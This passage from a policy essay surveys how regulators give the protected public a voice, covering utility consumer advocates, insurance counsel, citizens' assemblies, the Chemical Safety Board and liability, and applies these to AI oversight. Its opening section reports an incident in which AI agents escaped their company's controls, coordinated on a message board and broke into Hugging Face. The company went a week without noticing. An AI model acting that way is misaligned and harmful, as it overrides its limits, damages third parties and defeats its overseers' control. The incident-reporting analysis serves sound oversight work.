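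Public databases need no cooperation from companies. The AI Incident Database collects harms and near misses, mostly from news stories. Researchers can use it to see whether the same failure keeps happening at different companies, but they won't find incidents that no journalist heard about. The public could not have known about the agents' message board or the break-in until Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July.

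METR has proposed something closer to the nuclear programme. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR has already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Did the safeguards work?

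People can read a near miss as a warning or as proof that the safeguards work. In its report on the July incident, OpenAI stresses that its own customers' data and products were unaffected, and argues that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. One of the outside investigators, however, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

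A nuclear analyst would ask what stopped the event and how likely that was to fail. OpenAI's controls didn't stop this one, since the company didn't realise its agents were involved until a week after the attack had ended. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down. Many of the agents' runs had also ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. The outcome therefore depended on Hugging Face's defences and perhaps on luck. OpenAI may still be right about its product guardrails, and a regulator could check by running the saved records through them.

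The harder problem is that nobody has a good equivalent of the 1 per cent for AI. Engineers know how often pumps fail, but not how likely an escaped agent is to cause a disaster. If there were twelve break-ins a year and each had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, we should expect one catastrophe about every eight years. At 0.01 per cent, it would be one about every 830 years. A company and its critics could therefore accept the same incident count and reach very different estimates of the danger.

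An overseer could learn from how incidents change over time. If agents escaped more often each year, got further and went unnoticed for longer, safeguards would be falling behind, whatever the exact chance of a catastrophe. To see this trend, the overseer would need companies to count incidents the same way every year.

Reporting takes work, which gives companies a reason to ask for less of it. METR and Redwood used about $400,000 worth of computing credits on the July investigation. Investigating 80 incidents at that price would cost $32 million, although most investigations would be much smaller. Using a short form for every incident and fully investigating only the worst few would cost far less. The NRC screens its reports in a similar way.

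The cuts to American vehicle crash reports showed that even a cheap reporting system is vulnerable if officials can state its cost but not what they learned from it. California's yearly summaries could help by recording what the state learned. But unless the state lowers the threshold for reporting, the first summary may contain very few incidents, which readers could easily mistake for evidence that AI is safe.

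## Which arrangements give the protected public a voice, and do they work?

Even a regulator with good incident reports may hear mostly from firms about what the reports mean. Governments have tried several ways to represent the people a rule protects. The best tested is the official consumer advocate in American utility regulation.

### Lawyers for electricity customers

An American electricity company with a local monopoly normally needs a state commission's permission to raise its prices. The commission holds a hearing and decides, among other things, what return shareholders may earn on their investment. In most states a separate public office, the consumer advocate, argues for customers. A typical office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million in 2009, according to *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013). The advocate can read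 whatever the company files, call expert witnesses and appeal to a court. The commission can't simply ignore the advocate, because the law requires decisions to have some basis in the evidence.

In 2006, for example, Commonwealth Edison in Illinois asked for a return of 11 per cent. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers there, hired an expert who argued for much less. The commission allowed 10.045 per cent, slightly below the 10.19 per cent its own staff had recommended.

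States created most of these offices in the 1970s and 1980s, when rising fuel costs pushed up electricity bills. Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions*, studied 46 states, 31 of which set up an advocate between 1970 and 1995. Democratic governments were the most likely to do so, but mainly if they expected to lose power. In the study's model, a Democratic government with the weakest hold on office had a 20 per cent chance of creating an advocate in a given year, compared with less than 1 per cent for one with the firmest hold. Holburn and Vanden Bergh infer that insecure governments wanted to protect their policy from their successors.

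If so, it worked, since Fremeth and colleagues knew of no state that had abolished its advocate. A government could do the same soon after a disaster, before the public loses interest. But these states were responding to higher bills, which every customer could see.

Fremeth and colleagues measured the advocates' effect using all 1,349 major price reviews of 186 electricity companies between 1980 and 2007. They compared each state with itself over time and adjusted for interest rates, fuel costs and state politics. They also accounted for companies having some choice over when to face a review. A company was 14 percentage points less likely to face a review in a given year when an advocate was in place.

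Commissions allowed a return about 0.45 percentage points lower when there was an advocate. The average return was 13.5 per cent. For an average company in 2007, the reduction meant $7.9 million less income a year, or $6.12 off a household's annual bill. Commissions also shifted more of the companies' costs from households to business customers. That saved an average household another $42 a year, but that estimate relies on only three states that created an advocate after 1990.

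The main estimate draws on more states, about 16, but the advocates still might not have caused the effect. A state that becomes more sympathetic to consumers may both create an advocate and appoint tougher commissioners. Fremeth and colleagues tried to address this by predicting which states had an advocate from whether they had an ombudsman, who handles complaints about government. The estimated effect rose to 0.83 points. However, they chose this predictor partly because states with an ombudsman may be more pro-consumer, and that attitude could influence commissioners directly.

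A lower return isn't necessarily good for the public either. Suppose a gas company wants to replace old pipes, which would add $10 to each bill and prevent one explosion every 20 years. An advocate whose job is to keep bills down has a reason to oppose the work, and the family that the explosion would kill won't object because they don't know they are at risk. An advocate for safety would need a mandate that mentions safety and some protection from politicians, since governors appointed the advocate in 15 states and could choose someone who won't challenge the industry.

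In the 1970s the US government created advocates to appear before its own agencies. Stein (2012), in *Perilous Proxies*, found that they were short-lived and less successful than state advocates. Independence from political influence helped state advocates but hindered federal ones. Stein concluded that federal advocates do better when they have to answer to consumers.

### A fee of 5.7 cents

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz studied similar arrangements in insurance. His *Preventing capture through consumer empowerment programs* (2013) distinguishes government offices that speak for consumers from programmes that help independent consumer groups speak for themselves. According to Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *The Possibility of Preventing Capture*, he concluded that combining the two most successful forms could work especially well. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter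 summarise him as finding that programmes work better when consumer representatives share a clear purpose and have both expertise and public legitimacy.

Texas has a government office of this kind. The state collects 5.7 cents a year on certain insurance policies and gives about 39 per cent of the money to the office, which had roughly $1.3 million to spend in 2024. Because the payment is compulsory, Texas avoids the problem in the chimney example, where the residents could have matched the firms with 5p each but nobody could collect it.

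The Texas Office of Public Insurance Counsel's *Agency Strategic Plan* (2024) claims that the office's reviews of insurance prices saved consumers almost $23 for every dollar it received for this work. The office also checks the wording of policies, but finds that benefit hard to express in dollars because the work mostly preserves or extends protections. So even an official advocate can more easily show that it lowered a price than that it prevented a loss of protection. This could matter soon, because the Texas Legislature's *Insurance Code* abolishes the office on 1 September 2029 unless legislators renew it.

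State insurance regulators agree on model rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which relies on independent representatives. It selects them from consumer groups and elsewhere, and pays the expenses of those who need help. Its 2009 budget for this was $120,000, which one representative called "less than the salary of one industry lobbyist" (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned By Insurers*, 2009). Schwarcz, then a representative, said that most representatives had other jobs and could do little outside the meetings. In 2025 the association was still looking for more people who knew about home insurance (NAIC, 2025).

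The association's guidance on insurers' use of AI shows that consumer groups can be heard without getting what they ask for. They wanted it to address proxy discrimination, in which a program uses something like a postcode as a stand-in for race, but the guidance left this out. Its main author, Kathleen Birrane, said that regulators "were not going to get a bulletin that would be adopted" if they tackled such questions, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators defend close relationships with industry*. So the regulators knew about the problem but couldn't agree on it. A consumer representative can object at these meetings but, unlike a utility advocate, has no right to challenge the result in court.

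### A third seat at the table

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group three powers: access to everything the regulator knows, a seat in its negotiations with firms, and the same right to sue as the regulator. An inspector who trusts a bakery might agree to overlook a taped-down switch until Easter. A group with these powers could object, so the bakery would have to win over both. If the group went easy on the bakery in return for a donation, a rival group could compete for its place.

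Workplaces come closest to giving the people protected by safety rules a voice. In the Australian state of Victoria, safety representatives elected by staff can issue a notice requiring an employer to fix a breach, and the employer can ask an inspector to review it. Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995) found that British workplaces with safety committees whose worker members came from unions had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than workplaces where managers made safety decisions alone. Better-run firms may be more likely to have such committees, so the committees may not explain the whole difference.

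Bakers can see the tape on the switch, and they can vote out a representative who ignores it. People downwind of a chimney can do neither, so they would have to trust whichever group claimed to speak for them. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that a group that wants to punish every breach could ruin useful cooperation. The bakery, for example, might stop telling anyone about its flour dust.

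The political scientist Gunnar Trumbull is more optimistic. According to Moss and Carpenter, he argues that scattered interests organise far more often than theory predicts, and that their public legitimacy gives them influence. But his cases mostly involve consumer groups, and consumers may be easier to organise than people protected by safety rules because they know they belong to the group.

Regulators can also pay groups to take part. Ontario's energy board uses a levy on utilities to cover the costs of organisations that appear at its hearings. But large industrial and commercial customers dominated consumer representation there, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016). Payment helps groups that already exist, so it may do little for people who have never organised.

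Outreach can bring newcomers into rulemaking. Researchers at Cornell University ran a website, Regulation Room, that explained proposed transport rules in plain language and helped people write useful comments. But Farina, Newhart and Heidt (2012) drew on that experience in *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* to argue that agencies shouldn't encourage mass comments from people who know little about the proposal.

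When anyone can comment easily, fake comments are easy to submit too. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced 8.5 million of the fake comments, in favour of repeal, and one student generated 7.7 million against it.

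### Sixty people chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly avoids this problem because its organisers choose the participants. They draw a random sample of the population, adjust it for characteristics such as age and region, and pay people to spend several weekends hearing experts and discussing a question. The payment gives a resident a reason to spend thirty hours on the chimney rule, when even one unpaid hour would not have been worthwhile.

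Assemblies have sometimes had great influence. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising abortion law, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. But governments can ignore assemblies. France asked 150 people how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, and they made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass these on "without filter", but the government later dropped or weakened many of them.

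In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the EU, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing AI. Negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel came too late to affect its main terms. The panel then disbanded, whereas companies were still sending the Commission their views in 2025. An assembly seems best suited to questions of value, such as how much delay people would accept for a lower risk, and is poorly suited to checking whether a company's safety test is sound.

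### Investigators who can't fine anyone

On 26 May 2026 a chemical tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and killed 11 workers. Ten months earlier an inspection contractor had found the tank "not fit for continued service", according to OPB's *Longview chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, made this finding public in August, while it was still investigating why the tank failed. In September a state legislator proposed a rule for such tanks, as OPB reported in *Washington lawmaker proposes paper mill tank regulation after deadly Longview disaster* (2026).

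The Chemical Safety Board has no power to make rules or punish companies, so it can recommend a stricter rule without defending its own past decisions. The White House has repeatedly tried to close it. In 2025 the stated reason was that the board duplicated the work of the EPA and OSHA, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board faces elimination in White House FY 2026 budget proposal*. Those agencies do investigate chemical accidents, but they also write the rules that investigators might find inadequate.

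Congress gave the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) $14 million for 2026, only $400,000 less than the year before. The president's next proposal, CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*, again requested no funding for it. Safety+Health's *Trump administration wants to cut OSHA and MSHA budgets* reports that Congress had by then refused to close the board in five spending bills.

The board's defenders include the steelworkers' union and the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main lobby group. Chemical companies may value an investigator that can't fine them and that tells all plants what went wrong at one of them. So firms don't always oppose the safety institutions that burden them, at least when the burden is small.

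The board could still stop working without a vote to abolish it. Only two of its five seats were filled in November 2025, according to EPA OIG (2026), and both members' terms end in February 2027. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reports that the board had fewer than 50 employees and too few members for a quorum. Its chair argues that it "more than pays for itself" by preventing accidents. It has made more than 1,000 recommendations since 1998, but that count doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

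### Rules for relaxing rules

In 1981 NHTSA withdrew a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, a large car insurer, sued. In 1983 the US Supreme Court held that an agency must justify withdrawing a rule by the same standard as making one, and that NHTSA hadn't explained why it didn't require airbags. The agency issued a new rule the following year. State Farm had a reason to sue because it paid for crashes, so the case didn't depend on drivers knowing in advance that an airbag would save them. But a court can review the withdrawal of a rule only if someone with a right to sue challenges it.

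Governments could also require an agency to estimate how much protection the public would lose before it relaxes a rule. For the mixer rule, the agency would have to publish the 24 extra injuries next to the £3 million saved. An agency can comply in name only by describing the harm in words while giving the savings in money, as the EPA did for gas turbines. If nobody can estimate the harm, the agency could at least state how many injuries would offset the savings.

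Making rules harder to relax also keeps bad rules in place. Suppose 5,000 of the 20,000 mixers are countertop machines that can't hurt anyone. While the agency studies them, bakeries pay £750,000 a year for no safety benefit. The required analysis should therefore depend on what is at stake, so that a short engineering test is enough for a five-litre mixer.

An agency that is unsure about a rule can relax it for some firms first. Suppose it lifts the interlock requirement for a random 4,000 of the 20,000 mixers for a year and counts injuries. It should expect 1.2 injuries on those machines if the interlocks are useless, and six if they work as well as it believes. If it decides in advance to restore the rule after four or more injuries, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of restoring a useful rule and a 3 per cent chance of restoring a useless one.

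The agency has to set up the count before the trial starts. Ontario didn't do this before it privatised its water testing. Road safety is easier to measure because the United States already counted fatal crashes when Congress let states raise speed limits in 1995. Friedman, Hedeker and Richter (2009) attributed about 12,500 deaths over the next decade to the higher limits. Those deaths don't by themselves show that the higher limits were wrong, since drivers also saved time.

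If the rule works, a trial leads to extra injuries, about five in the mixer example. A trial is also almost useless for rare disasters, because one year without a disaster is even weaker evidence than the ten at the chemical stores.

Regular review dates can help correct rules that are too strict or too lax, but much depends on what happens if nobody acts. Inaction may end a useful rule if it expires by default, or leave an outdated one in place if it continues by default. American law requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, but it cut the annual limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre in 1997 to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. OSHA has no such timetable for its outdated limits on chemicals in workplace air. The two agencies also differ in other ways, including the evidence courts demand of them.

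Moss and Carpenter report a proposal by Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz that OIRA, the White House office that reviews new rules, should also examine agencies' failures to act. James Kwak, another contributor to Moss and Carpenter's book, suggests employing independent "devil's advocates" inside agencies. Such an official could ask who had benefited from the mixer rule even if no baker wrote in, but colleagues may learn to ignore someone whose job is to disagree.

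### Making future losses cost something now

Liability gives a firm a reason to prevent harm even if no regulator asks it to. If a firm must pay for the damage it causes, an insurer will charge it for the risk in advance, so future victims' losses appear in this year's accounts. If a factory has a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that would cost £10 million, an insurer would charge at least £100,000 a year, and should lower the price by about £50,000 if a new valve halves the risk.

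Liability fails when a firm can't pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with £50 million in assets has a 1 per cent yearly chance of doing £5 billion of harm. A £5 million safeguard that halves the risk would prevent £25 million of expected harm a year, but would reduce the company's expected loss by only £250,000. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that regulation has the advantage when harm could exceed a firm's assets or when victims are unlikely to sue. A cancer patient who can't tell which factory made her ill, for example, is unlikely to sue, so she goes unheard in court as well as in regulatory consultations.

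Governments can make insurance compulsory, but insurers also have limited funds. American law requires nuclear plant operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together cover about $16 billion. Above that, the operators aren't liable, and Congress would have to decide who pays.

### What would carry over to AI

An official advocate could help with common AI harms such as wrongful job rejections. Before the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, an advocate with a right to see companies' test results could have supplied the estimate of harm that the Commission lacked. To have as much influence as the advocates in the American utility hearings, this advocate would also need a right to go to court, and the Commission would have to respond to its evidence.

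Trial relaxations could also work for hiring software, because a program may make thousands of decisions a month and researchers can check a sample of them. Such trials would be useless, and possibly dangerous, for testing safeguards against a catastrophe. An agency could still require an estimate of how much protection would be lost, but experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a hundred.

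Liability works well for AI harms that victims can notice and trace, such as a hacked company's losses. It works less well for biased hiring, because a rejected applicant would first have to find out that a program was to blame. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to get evidence and sue. Even the richest AI company might be unable to pay for the largest possible harms, and insurers have little past experience to base premiums on.

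An independent investigator seems better suited to rare and serious incidents, because it needs only one case to start. To investigate AI incidents, it would need a legal right to see companies' records and permission to study near misses, so that it doesn't have to wait for deaths. The Chemical Safety Board's experience suggests that it would also need secure funding and a way to fill vacant board seats.

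AI also poses a problem for national bodies because it can harm people in other countries. A Texan advocate answers to Texan customers and has no mandate to speak for a person in Kenya whom an American model might harm. Aviation has partly solved this problem for investigations. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered can send representatives. AI has no such arrangement, so if escaped agents attacked a country's hospitals, that country might have to ask a foreign company for the records.
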